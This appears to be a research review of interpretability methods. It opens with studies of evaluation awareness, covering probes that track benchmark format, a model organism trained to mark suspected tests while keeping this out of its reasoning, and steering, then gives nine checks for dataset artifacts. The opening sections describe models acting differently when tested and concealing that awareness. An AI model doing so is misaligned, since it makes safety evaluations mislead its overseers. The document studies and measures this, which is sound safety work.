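Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, its test results will make it look safer than it is. A model's writing is a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When the institute asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned testing unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

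Researchers have looked for evaluation awareness in activations, commonly by training a probe to separate benchmark questions from messages that real users sent to a chatbot. Benchmark questions tend to have a rigid layout, such as four options lettered A to D, so the probe could succeed by detecting the layout.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a crossed design, which combined both contexts with both formats:

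- **Benchmark questions** came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.
- **Chat messages** were the opening messages of conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users had shared.
- **Rewritten chat messages** were ShareGPT messages that another language model, DeepSeek-V3, had turned into multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.
- **Conversational test prompts** were the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a benchmark about reasoning over conversations.

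The standard probe learned from the first two groups only. A second probe learned from all four, with the label following context rather than format. The table gives the share of each group that the probes classified as evaluation at layer 24:

| Prompts | Correct answer | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
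| Chat messages | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten chat messages | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe followed the format almost perfectly at every layer for which Devbunova gives figures. Length does not explain this. Benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters, against 113 for chat messages, so Devbunova picked chat messages with a similar spread of lengths before training the probe. Formal language doesn't explain it either. When DeepSeek reworded the chat messages in an academic tone but left them as free text, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation.

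In some rewritten messages, DeepSeek had filled in the answer as well as writing the question. These answers partly hid another artifact, the probe's response to multiple-choice format. The probe classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before Devbunova removed the answers, and 94–95% afterwards.

### What the second probe may have learned

Devbunova concludes that the probe trained on all four groups learned the context, but it may instead have learned to recognise what ShareGPT users ask about. Both deployment groups come from ShareGPT and neither evaluation group does, and rewriting a message changes its layout but keeps its subject. The probe was tested on prompts from the same four groups, so its good results fit either explanation. The ShareGPT explanation is an inference from how the groups were put together, and nobody has tested it.

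The conversational test prompts make the second explanation more likely. Devbunova used only the first line of each MuTual dialogue, as an approximation of a conversational test. A single line contains no question to answer and no sign that it comes from a benchmark, yet the probe classified all of these prompts correctly. It probably relied on their style, their subject, or their length, which was shorter than that of the other prompts.

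Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, and neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. Devbunova takes this as a reason not to use such probes as general safety monitors. The result also suggests that the probes learned what MMLU, ARC, GSM8K and MuTual look like, because the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts are tests too, and a probe that recognised tests in any format should have picked out at least some of them. The result isn't decisive, because harmful requests in a benchmark can look just like those from a user, and the model itself may not have recognised them as tests.

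### Format as a real clue

If a chat message is rewritten with four lettered options, the standard probe for evaluation awareness would give the same result whether or not the model had inferred anything from the layout. Most text in that layout comes from tests, so a model could recognise tests by their format, much as it could recognise a forum page by the word "Permalink". The format would then be part of how the model's evaluation awareness works.

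There is good evidence that models use format when asked to judge whether a prompt is an evaluation. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models to classify prompts as evaluation or deployment and explain their answers. A larger model then sorted the explanations. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned the format or artificial-looking details such as made-up website names. Near 12 billion parameters, this fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons concerned the purpose of the prompt or a benchmark the model recognised.

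Explanations like these may not reflect what the model computed, as Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge, so their other experiments are more convincing. They estimated how much each token contributed to the answer in two models of the same family. In the smaller model, the top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total contribution, and these were mostly multiple-choice markers and stiff exam phrasing. In the larger model, the top 5% accounted for about 45%.

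They also had a language model replace exam-like phrases with more natural ones in 200 prompts that the models had classified as evaluation. On average, this changed the classification of 48.2% of the prompts, compared with 27.0% for a steering vector and 70.5% for both together. Some of their data came from GSM8K and from WildChat, a collection of real chats. These two datasets already differ in format, so the figures may exaggerate how much models depend on format elsewhere.

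### A replication with 37 models

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models to classify 500 chat transcripts as evaluation or deployment. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen deployment transcript. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Twenty-four models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

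On Devbunova's crossed data, the best of 32 runs scored only 0.622. The score for instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, and the score for instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Both models classified more than 90% of the benchmark questions correctly but almost none of the rewritten chat messages. If the four groups were the same size, a model that used only format would score exactly 0.5, because it would correctly rank benchmark questions above chat messages, wrongly rank rewritten chat messages above conversational test prompts, and tie on the other comparisons.

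This drop probably makes the models look worse than they are, since nobody could tell from one line of MuTual dialogue that it belongs to a benchmark. The scores are also hard to interpret. Gemma 3 1B scored highest, although models of that size were near chance on the transcripts. Phi-4-mini scored 0.329, which is further from 0.5 than the best score, so its answers followed something in the prompts that was inversely related to the labels.

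Nayan and colleagues also ran a small pilot study of SAE features in Gemma 3 1B. In their first dataset, feature 547 activated more strongly on the test prompts than on the deployment prompts. But in the crossed data, its average activation was between 1.0 and 2.7 on every group in benchmark format and between 13.8 and 46.6 on every conversational group, whatever the context.

Feature 15800 is closer to a source marker. It averaged 12.3 on the genuine benchmark questions and at most 1.7 on everything else, including the chat messages rewritten in benchmark format. The tokens most associated with it include "Statements" and "enunciado", Spanish for "statement". Some MMLU questions ask the reader to judge "Statement 1" and "Statement 2", so the feature may respond to that benchmark's template. Nayan and colleagues treat the whole pilot as exploratory.

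### Probes that survived rewriting

Nayan and colleagues argue that models represent the difference between evaluation and deployment even when their answers don't show it. They trained a probe on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), using 400 prompts labelled evaluation or deployment, then altered the prompts in four ways. The probe's AUC stayed at 0.98 or higher, while Gemma 2 9B's own accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%.

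These alterations were a weak test of the probe, because three of the four add the same passage to every prompt and leave the original words in place. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that a classifier using only word counts separates the two classes in this dataset with an AUC of 0.993. The evaluation prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions, in which words such as "choices" and "would" are common, while the deployment prompts are real requests, with words such as "write" and "me". A probe that had learned only these differences would also keep working when a passage was added at the top or bottom. The fourth, a neutral paraphrase, is a better test, but a multiple-choice question usually still reads like one after paraphrasing.

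The fall in Gemma's accuracy is also less striking than it looks, because it appears to come from the version whose added passage describes the assistant as an AI undergoing testing. In this version, Gemma's accuracy rose by 5 points on the evaluation prompts and fell by 52.5 points on the deployment prompts. The model had mostly started to classify real requests as tests, which is a sensible response to a message announcing a test.

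Probes did worse on the crossed data. Nayan and colleagues built a direction at each layer of ten Gemma models, using a separate contrast set. At the best layer, the AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.75 across the models. Averaged over all layers, it ranged from 0.46 to 0.60, so choosing the best of several dozen layers accounts for some of the apparent success. They did not train these directions on ShareGPT or the benchmarks, which makes the result more persuasive than the 100% from Devbunova's second probe. However, the evaluation and deployment prompts come from different sources, and a direction could separate them for that reason.

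Noël tested how high a score can result from choosing the best layer alone. In 2026, Manek had published scores for four Qwen2.5 models, using a direction that averages the differences within 204 pairs of prompts. Noël randomly flipped the sign of each difference, so that the average no longer distinguished evaluation from deployment, and scored the result in the same way. The scores for these randomized directions, measured as distance from 0.5 at the best layer, were between 70% and 116% of the published scores. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was below the average for randomized directions under both versions of the prompt in Manek's code.

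One published finding held up. Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2025 that probe scores rise with model size, with a correlation of 0.600 across 15 models. Correcting for the search over layers reduced the correlation only to 0.561. But Noël could not run the test with meaningless directions on those models. Noël also stresses that all of these results concern the measuring method, so models may well represent evaluation.

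### Steering towards "evaluation"

The best evidence for a real internal variable comes from steering. Nayan and colleagues added a direction for evaluation to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers at once. This reduced the model's AUC on the chat transcripts by up to 0.123, while a random direction at the same layers changed it by 0.009. Steering also made the model classify every SAD deployment prompt as evaluation, and it raised or lowered the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points. Random directions had none of these effects. Adding a direction at a single layer had hardly any effect in three other models.

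The comparison with random directions shows that general disruption did not cause the effects, but it doesn't show that the direction represents evaluation, because a direction for benchmark format would probably also have a larger effect than a random one.

The results for harmful requests give some reason to doubt that the direction represents "someone is testing me". Steering towards evaluation made the model comply more often, but when Nayan and colleagues added a sentence saying that a grader would assess the response, compliance fell by an average of 4.8 percentage points across 35 models. If the direction did represent being tested, one would expect steering and the added sentence to shift compliance the same way. This compares one model with an average over many, so it is only suggestive.

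Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures of evaluation awareness across their models, and only one of the 15 correlations between the measures was significant. A model's skill at classifying transcripts did not predict its result on the crossed data or how well a probe worked on it. If all six measures reflected the same awareness, more of the correlations should have been significant.

### Matched prompt pairs

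A contrast set can avoid many of these differences by keeping the task the same and changing only a sentence that presents it as a test or as ordinary use. Noël wrote six sentences of each kind and combined them into 36 pairs. Directions computed from the same pair on different halves of the tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. But directions from different pairs had an average similarity of only 0.37, although all of them were supposed to represent the same thing.

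The choice of sentence pair could reverse the conclusion about whether scores rise or fall with model size. Across the four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between probe score and model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 depending on the pair. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Four models are very few for a correlation, but each pair's trend stayed largely the same when Noël recomputed it on separate halves of the test prompts. Only 0.8% of the variation in scores came from consistent differences between models. Averaging over many sentence pairs would help, whereas adding test prompts would hardly make a difference.

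*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) derived a direction from 16 matched pairs, in which the model is talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. In all six models tested, with 7 to 49 billion parameters, this direction separated evaluation from deployment with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. The test prompts were not matched, however. The deployment prompts came from WildChat and the evaluation prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, so the direction could still have separated them by source.

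Heidari and colleagues also checked whether the direction predicted which answers mentioned testing when all the prompts came from a single source, using 1,000 MASK prompts. The correlation was below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions. The direction therefore separated two datasets but predicted very little within one of them, as one would expect if it partly tracked source. However, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no hint of awareness, which left little variation to predict.

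Steering with the direction made models mention testing more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. It is less clear whether steering made them recognise that they were being tested. The direction comes from sentences that name "an AI evaluator", so adding it may just lead the models to write about evaluators, as amplifying a feature for the word "primary" made a model write "school".

### A label for each prompt

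All of these studies label prompts by their source or framing, which doesn't show whether the model recognised a particular prompt as a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to label that recognition directly by training a model to reveal it. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 artificial documents describing a fictional family of models, the X100 series, that add the symbol "§" to their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training discouraged the model from discussing evaluation or the symbol in its reasoning.

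The next table shows how often the model wrote the symbol when the system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) identified it as an X100 model. In the last column, the system prompt also described the conversation as an evaluation.

| Prompts | X100 only | X100 and "evaluation" |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | 99.9% | 99.8% |
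| Safety questions in multiple-choice format (SG-Bench) | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| HarmBench | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Tests of misconduct by AI agents (Agentic Misalignment) | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| WildChat | 14.8% | 62.1% |

The model nearly always marked familiar test questions but rarely marked harmful requests, although both came from benchmarks. A label based on source would have been wrong about most of the HarmBench prompts. Multiple-choice format alone was not enough to make the model mark a question either, since it marked fewer than a fifth of the safety questions in that format.

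Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model wrote it. They tested ten probes, including one based on the same 16 matched pairs, as well as two other kinds of method. They built every method on the original model, so none could learn what the symbol meant. None predicted the symbol reliably.

The symbol is an imperfect label, perhaps partly because of another dataset artifact. For the later stage of training, Donnelly and colleagues kept only benchmark prompts where the model had written the symbol and WildChat prompts where it had not. The model may therefore have learned to write the symbol for prompts that resemble those benchmarks. This can't be the whole explanation, because describing a WildChat conversation as an evaluation raised the rate at which the model wrote the symbol from 14.8% to 62.1%. But if the symbol partly tracks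 resemblance to certain benchmarks, a good probe for evaluation awareness could fail to predict it.

### The full stop at the end

The case that most resembles leftover page text comes from Kantamneni and colleagues, whose 113 tasks included distinguishing AI-written from human-written text. They found one sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature that could do this with an AUC of 0.82. The feature was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation, but a researcher might have mistaken it for a feature for AI authorship.

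They then found that the AI texts, from ChatGPT-3.5, more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. Their method used only the activation at the last token, so this small difference could have a large effect. The stray spaces probably come from how someone copied or stored the human texts, rather than from how people write.

The fault was in the dataset, and it affected an ordinary probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a logistic regression probe for the same task over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it was most active on punctuation. The SAE made the problem easier to notice because its features already had descriptions, but the probe alone could have revealed it. Unlike in the forum example, nobody had claimed that the feature controlled anything. Kantamneni and colleagues found the artifact in their own data and did not use the feature for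 steering.

Other features in the same study are similarly suspect. For example, a feature for strings of numbers and mathematical notation identified headlines from the Obama administration with an AUC of 0.782, for no obvious reason.

An unexpected result can also mean that the labels are wrong. One feature seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, but its output often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of acceptable and unacceptable sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models classify 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority answer differed from the label for 25% of them. Many of the sentences the feature had seemed to get wrong were in fact ungrammatical.

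### Features that respond to strings

A feature with a sensible description can also follow the spelling of a word instead of its meaning. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined features in Llama 3.1 8B. One late-layer feature described as "references to coffee" responded to the token "coff", which also begins "coffin". Given a sentence about a funeral where five people lowered something, the normal model wrote about a coffin, but with the feature suppressed it used words such as "casket". Another feature, supposedly for Morocco, responded to "mor" in words such as "morsel".

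Someone who tested the coffee feature only on texts about drinks would have correctly found that it detects coffee and can suppress it, but the description would still have been wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a related limit in a feature for mentions of living rooms, which had an AUC of 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 on French ones.

Ronge and colleagues also found features that were active on more than 90% of all tokens. One feature described as being about climate change was active on 96.67% of tokens, so the description can't fully explain what it responds to. Others were most active on the special token that marks the start of every input. One of these, a first-layer feature described as "HTML or CSS structures and elements", reached a strength of 244 on the start token and never came close to that on ordinary text.

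The start token could create a false difference between two sets of texts if their lengths differ. Suppose a feature has a strength of 150 on that token and zero on everything else. Its average will be 15 over a text of ten tokens and 1.5 over a text of a hundred. If blunt replies are short and polite paragraphs are long, this feature will rank high as a bluntness feature, although it is equally active at the start of every text. A researcher can avoid this by leaving the start token out of the average. This example is hypothetical, as Ronge and colleagues did not report such a mistake in a published study.

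A feature's description can still be useful when the feature responds strongly to the start token. Ronge and colleagues amplified two such features, one for monetary values and one for weight loss, and the model's output moved towards those subjects, though more erratically than with other features. They do not know why this works. They chose individual examples to show what can go wrong, so their results don't indicate how common these features are.

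### Features for reasoning

Ma and colleagues' study of features that seemed to represent reasoning is the broadest challenge to published features. Earlier researchers had reported that amplifying such features made models reason at greater length and with more confidence. Ma and colleagues found that many of the candidates responded to a few inserted words, and that none of the others they examined passed a stricter test.

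In that test, text without reasoning counted against a feature if it activated the feature to more than half its highest strength on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase of a reasoning text counted against a feature if it reduced the feature's activation to less than 5% of that strength. Gemini 3 Pro had up to ten rounds to find both kinds of counterexample, so it might find some even for a fairly good feature. It also made the final judgement on each feature. No feature passed, so it is hard to know how often the test would wrongly reject one.

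The results make it unlikely that any of these features responds only to reasoning. Ma and colleagues looked mainly at middle and later layers, where features depend less on individual tokens, so features driven by tokens should have been harder to find. They accept that a feature could combine a verbal cue with some part of the reasoning process.

Ma and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 12B on two difficult benchmarks while amplifying the three top-ranked features in one layer. On AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy went from 26.7% without amplification to 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% for the three features. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it went from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is large, although the paper describes the changes as minimal or negative. Amplifying the features clearly affected the model but did not improve its reasoning.

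The experiment amplified the features at only one strength, so a lower strength might have worked better. Even if scores had improved, that would not have shown what the features represent. Ma and colleagues point out that amplifying a feature for the word "wait" can make a model write "wait" more often, and that simple changes to wording can raise scores on tests like these.

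## How can an artifact be told from a mechanism?

The researcher with the bluntness direction can check it in at least nine ways. Some take minutes and need only the texts, while the most demanding requires training a language model again. It makes sense to start with the quick checks, because they often show which markers the later ones should target. Any check can mislead, so the pattern across several matters more than a single result.

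### 1. Sort the texts by word counts

The researcher trains a simple classifier on word counts, without using the language model. The usual weighting, TF-IDF, gives more importance to words that occur in few texts. If this classifier separates the two sets almost perfectly, a probe could do the same by detecting vocabulary. The words with the largest weights are suspect, and in the forum example they would include "Permalink" and "Reply".

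*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both a word-count classifier and always guessing the most common label. The margin over word counts can be very small. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that word counts alone detected sycophantic answers from Gemma 3 12B with an AUC of 0.91 on one dataset and 0.97 on another, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the activation probe. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 0.03 to 0.08.

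A high score doesn't prove that there is an artifact, because the classifier might be relying on words that blunt people use, such as "nonsense", rather than on "Permalink". Its weights are therefore worth checking. A low score isn't conclusive either, since word counts ignore line breaks and most word order. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) points out that they also miss the meaning of phrases such as "not bad". A probe could therefore outperform the word counts by using either meaning or layout.

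An older baseline addresses a different worry, that the probe has learned the task by itself and reveals little about the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones:

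| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more complex probe was barely more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the model. Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a baseline for probes, but control tasks don't detect confounders. A probe that relied on "Permalink" would look highly selective, because the word separates the two sets but wouldn't help predict random labels.

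*Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that activations contain nothing useful for predicting the random labels. Its prompting-based probe got 74.48% of them right, although other tests suggested that the probe learned little by itself.

### 2. Read the tokens behind the direction

Next, the researcher runs a wide range of texts through the model and lists the tokens whose activations lie furthest along the direction. The researcher also uses the logit lens to list the tokens that the direction makes more likely. If the lists are full of button labels and timestamps, the direction probably represents forum pages. Kantamneni and colleagues read the most active tokens for their AI authorship feature and noticed that it responded to full stops.

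A list without markers is much weaker evidence. Attention can carry information from "Permalink" to later words, so a direction for forum pages might be most active on ordinary words in the middle of a post. The direction might also make insults more likely, because forum posts contain them. The second list would then look like one from a direction for bluntness.

As a related check on a vector that is supposed to improve a model's answers, *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* recommends measuring the vector's cosine similarity with the directions that raise the scores of the answer labels. A high value suggests that the vector just makes one answer more likely.

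### 3. Strip the page chrome and recompute

The researcher removes page chrome from both sets, using the same rules for each, and computes the direction again. If the new direction differs from the old one and no longer makes the model blunter, the old one probably depended on the page chrome.

If the effect survives, other markers may still be responsible. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular collection of 44,898 real and fake news articles. All the real ones came from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones came from sites that fact-checkers had flagged. The tag "(Reuters)" appeared in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. It looked like an obvious shortcut, but removing it barely affected a word-count classifier:

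| Text given to the classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| Original articles | 0.9935 |
| Reuters tag removed | 0.9886 |
| Tag and duplicate articles removed | 0.9814 |
| The 1,000 most heavily weighted words removed as well | 0.9263 |

Here F1 falls when the classifier misses fake articles or flags real ones. Without the tag, the classifier relied on newswire habits such as "said" and the names of weekdays to identify real articles. For fake ones, it relied on web-publishing text such as "featured image" and "getty images", which resembles the leftover labels in the forum example. Verma concludes that deleting words can't rid this collection of artifacts, because the real and fake articles differ in their whole style of writing.

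Stripping can also remove content. A rule that deletes "Reply" would damage the sentence "Reply when you've read the manual", and a rule that drops very short lines would delete "No." and "Wrong.", which may be the bluntest posts on the page. A weaker effect after cleaning could therefore mean that the researcher removed some of the bluntness along with the artifacts.

### 4. Move the markers to the other class

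The researcher can move "Reply" and "Permalink" from the forum posts into the encyclopaedia paragraphs instead of deleting them. If the original direction now scores the polite paragraphs as blunt, it tracks the markers. The equivalent test for images is to paste the source tag from the horse photographs onto a picture of a sports car.

Recomputing the vector from the altered texts shows how much of the original came from each source. In the earlier mean-difference example, the vector had 2 units of behaviour and 8 units of marker. Swapping the markers reverses the marker gap but leaves the behaviour gap alone:

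$$v_{\text{original}} = B + 0.8M \qquad v_{\text{swapped}} = B - 0.8M$$

The average of the two vectors is $B$, and half their difference is $0.8M$. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.88, so they point in nearly opposite directions, although the researcher built both to represent bluntness. If the contrast set had no marker problem, they would be the same.

This calculation assumes that the effects of the behaviour and the marker add up, which may not hold in a real model. "Permalink" is also unusual under an encyclopaedia paragraph about volcanoes, and that oddness may itself affect the score. The marker's position matters too, especially if the researcher records only the last token's activation. Pasting neutral words of similar length in the same places would show how much any insertion changes the score.

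### 5. Build a crossed design

A crossed design for the forum example uses blunt and polite texts from both the forum and the encyclopaedia. The researcher subtracts polite from blunt within each site and averages the two results, so that differences between the sites cancel out. If the effect then disappears, the original direction probably depended on the site.

Polite forum posts are easy to find, but blunt encyclopaedia paragraphs have to be specially written. Devbunova likewise had to create chat messages in exam format. A language model sorted existing messages by the kind of benchmark question they could become, and Devbunova dropped those that fitted none. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the rest, with instructions to preserve the task and not to mention a test or indicate the right answer. To match lengths in the main comparison, Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length ranges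 and drew as many chat messages as questions from each, for 1,076 texts per group. With this design, Devbunova found that the usual probe tracked the format of the texts.

Rewriting can introduce new artifacts, such as the answers that DeepSeek filled in. Similarly, a language model asked to make encyclopaedia paragraphs blunt might use the same few phrases each time, and those phrases would then become markers of bluntness.

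Crossing also balances only the properties that the researcher thought of. In Devbunova's data, for example, the source still went with the label.

### 6. Hold out whole sources

Researchers often test a probe or direction on a random held-out sample. If the sample comes from the same sites as the training data, it contains the same markers, and a direction that tracks "Permalink" will pass easily. A better test is to build the direction from some sites and try it on others. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the direction depended on something specific to the first sites.

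Verma compared the two kinds of test on the news collection by training on some subject categories and testing on others. Verma also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, for the task. On a random sample, its F1 was 0.9993, against 0.9905 for the word-count classifier. On the held-out categories, its F1 fell to 0.26, although it scored 0.9995 on validation articles from the training categories.

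Much of this collapse came from the proportion of fake articles, which fell from 46% in the random sample to 12% in the held-out categories. When Verma resampled the articles to equalise the proportions, DistilBERT scored 0.69 and the word-count classifier 0.94. DistilBERT, the more powerful model, had apparently learned the shortcut more thoroughly.

The choice of held-out sources matters. Training on older articles and testing on newer ones barely changed the results, because the publishers' styles had stayed the same. But every classifier was close to chance on a separate collection of fact-checked political statements, with AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57. Those statements averaged about 18 words and the news articles 415, so length and type of text probably explain some of the drop.

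In the forum example, testing on a second forum wouldn't help if that forum also had a "Reply" button under each post. The researcher would need blunt and polite texts of other kinds, such as book reviews and emails.

### 7. Compare with other directions

The simplest comparison is with random directions of the same length. If they make the model just as blunt, any disturbance of that size is enough to cause the effect. Passing this test is weak evidence of a mechanism, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to almost everything meaningful, including forum markers.

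A direction built from the markers alone is a much better comparison. The researcher runs the same encyclopaedia paragraphs through the model with and without "Reply" and "Permalink", subtracts the average activations without the markers from the average with them, and scales the result to the length of the bluntness vector. If adding this direction makes the model equally blunt, the markers are enough to explain the original effect.

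Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, propose comparing a steering vector with one built the same way for a competing target. They built vectors for Kantian ethics, which judges acts by rules, and utilitarianism, which judges them by their effect on welfare. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how far it applied each framework.

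Asking the model for one framework raised that framework's score and lowered the other's, but in each of three models the Kantian and utilitarian vectors moved both scores alike, with differences of at most a few hundredths. At the lower strength, a fifth to more than half of the matched pairs gave identical answers, although in one model most of these were the same as the unsteered answer. Only 5–8% of a vector's squared length was specific to its framework. Most of the rest seemed to represent a request to apply some ethical framework.

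The method could separate other targets, since vectors built the same way for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone each moved the model towards the intended tone. The main test of the ethical vectors used only eight situations, but two further sets with 24 more gave the same result.

In the forum example, the researcher could build a gratitude vector by subtracting the encyclopaedia average from the average for thankful forum posts. If the bluntness and gratitude vectors both increase insults and thanks by similar amounts, both probably represent forum pages.

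Shuffling the labels of the contrast set doesn't always give a neutral comparison. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, a vector from shuffled labels switched the model's answers just as the original had, while random vectors of equal length did nothing. The shuffled vector still lay along the direction for the answer label, possibly because the two shuffled groups contained slightly different numbers of each label by chance, and scaling the vector to a fixed length amplified that difference.

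### 8. Project the marker direction out

If $m$ is the marker direction scaled to length 1, the researcher can remove it from a steering vector $v$ with

$$v_{\text{clean}} = v - (v \cdot m)\,m$$

Here $v \cdot m$ is the amount of $v$ that lies along $m$. In the earlier example, this removes the 8 units of marker and leaves the 2 units of behaviour. The cleaned vector is only about a quarter as long, and a weak effect might just mean that the push was too small, so the researcher should also test it at the original length. If the effect is absent at both lengths, the marker probably caused the original effect.

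Projecting out the marker direction works well when that direction is known and distinct, as when Xenos and colleagues removed a planted topic from their vectors. When the marker and behaviour directions overlap, projection also removes part of the behaviour direction. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, only 60% of the behaviour direction's length would remain. Xenos and colleagues also cite research showing that even directions at right angles can affect each other's behaviours.

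Erasing directions from the activations can do more damage. When Ravuru and Srivastava did this to stop BERT from relying on several surface patterns, its accuracy on ordinary test questions about entailment fell by about 15 percentage points.

It would be convenient to clean a vector without having to identify the marker. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, tried to do this in four steps:

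1. Run the two sets of texts through the model and convert the activations into SAE features.
2. Rank the features by how much their average strength differs between the sets.
3. Keep the top features, set the others to zero, and convert the result back into activations.
4. Compute the steering vector from these cleaned activations.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on six behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, keeping between 1,000 and 10,000 of the SAE's 131,072 features. They defined the success rate as the increase in the share of 50 answers that showed the intended behaviour. For difference-of-means vectors, the best setting raised the success rate from 38% to 46% for coordinating with other AIs and from 16% to 26% for sycophancy, but lowered it from 34% to 32% for refusal. Some of the smaller gains may be chance, because one answer changes the rate by two percentage points and they compared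 the best of four settings with a single ordinary vector.

The method is unlikely to remove "Permalink" because it discards features that differ little between the sets, and a marker found under every forum post but in no encyclopaedia paragraph differs as much as possible. The method could even increase the marker's share of the vector.

### 9. Retrain on cleaned text

The check that takes the most compute is to train two small language models, one on ordinary web text and one on the same text without page chrome. The researcher then steers each model with a vector built from the original, uncleaned contrast set. If "Permalink" made the first model blunter only because training linked it with forum posts, steering should have much less effect on the second model.

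Few researchers can retrain a large model on data with the button labels removed, and a small model may behave differently. Training runs also differ by chance, so the comparison needs several runs with the labels and several without. A model trained without the labels could still learn to recognise forums from usernames or slang.

For classifiers, retraining is much easier. Ravuru and Srivastava trained an extra model on surface patterns alone, then gave less weight to examples the extra model could predict confidently. This raised BERT's accuracy by 12.58 percentage points on a test designed to mislead models that rely on word overlap, and lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by no more than 1.2 points.

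### The forum example in three models

Suppose the researcher runs all nine checks on three language models, using the same contrast set and steering vectors that all have the same length. Without steering, 20% of each model's answers are blunt, and the original vector raises this to 60%. All the numbers here are invented.

| Check | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accuracy of word counts on the contrast set | 99% | 99% | 99% |
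| 2. Page labels among the 20 most active tokens | 17 | 2 | 8 |
| 3. Blunt answers with a vector from stripped texts | 24% | 57% | 41% |
| 4. Polite paragraphs that score as blunt after markers are added | 92% | 4% | 45% |
| 5. Blunt answers with a vector from the crossed design | 23% | 57% | 40% |
| 6. Accuracy on new kinds of source (chance is 50%) | 52% | 88% | 67% |
| 7. Blunt answers with a random vector | 21% | 21% | 21% |
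| 7. Blunt answers with a marker-only vector | 58% | 23% | 42% |
| 8. Blunt answers with the marker direction removed | 22% | 58% | 38% |
| 9. Blunt answers in a small version trained on cleaned text | 25% | 58% | 43% |

The word-count result depends only on the texts, so it is the same for every model. It shows that the contrast set could produce an artifact, but not whether it did.

In model A, the direction is almost certainly an artifact of the forum pages. The markers alone make the model nearly as blunt as the original vector does, and the effect almost disappears when the researcher strips, balances or removes them.

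In model B, page labels explain very little, and the direction tracks bluntness in new kinds of text. The researcher still needs to check whether it affects the model's answers in ordinary conversations. If ablating the direction in chats with no forum text reduced blunt answers from 20% to 6%, while ablating random directions left them at 19%, this would be good evidence for a mechanism when combined with the other results.

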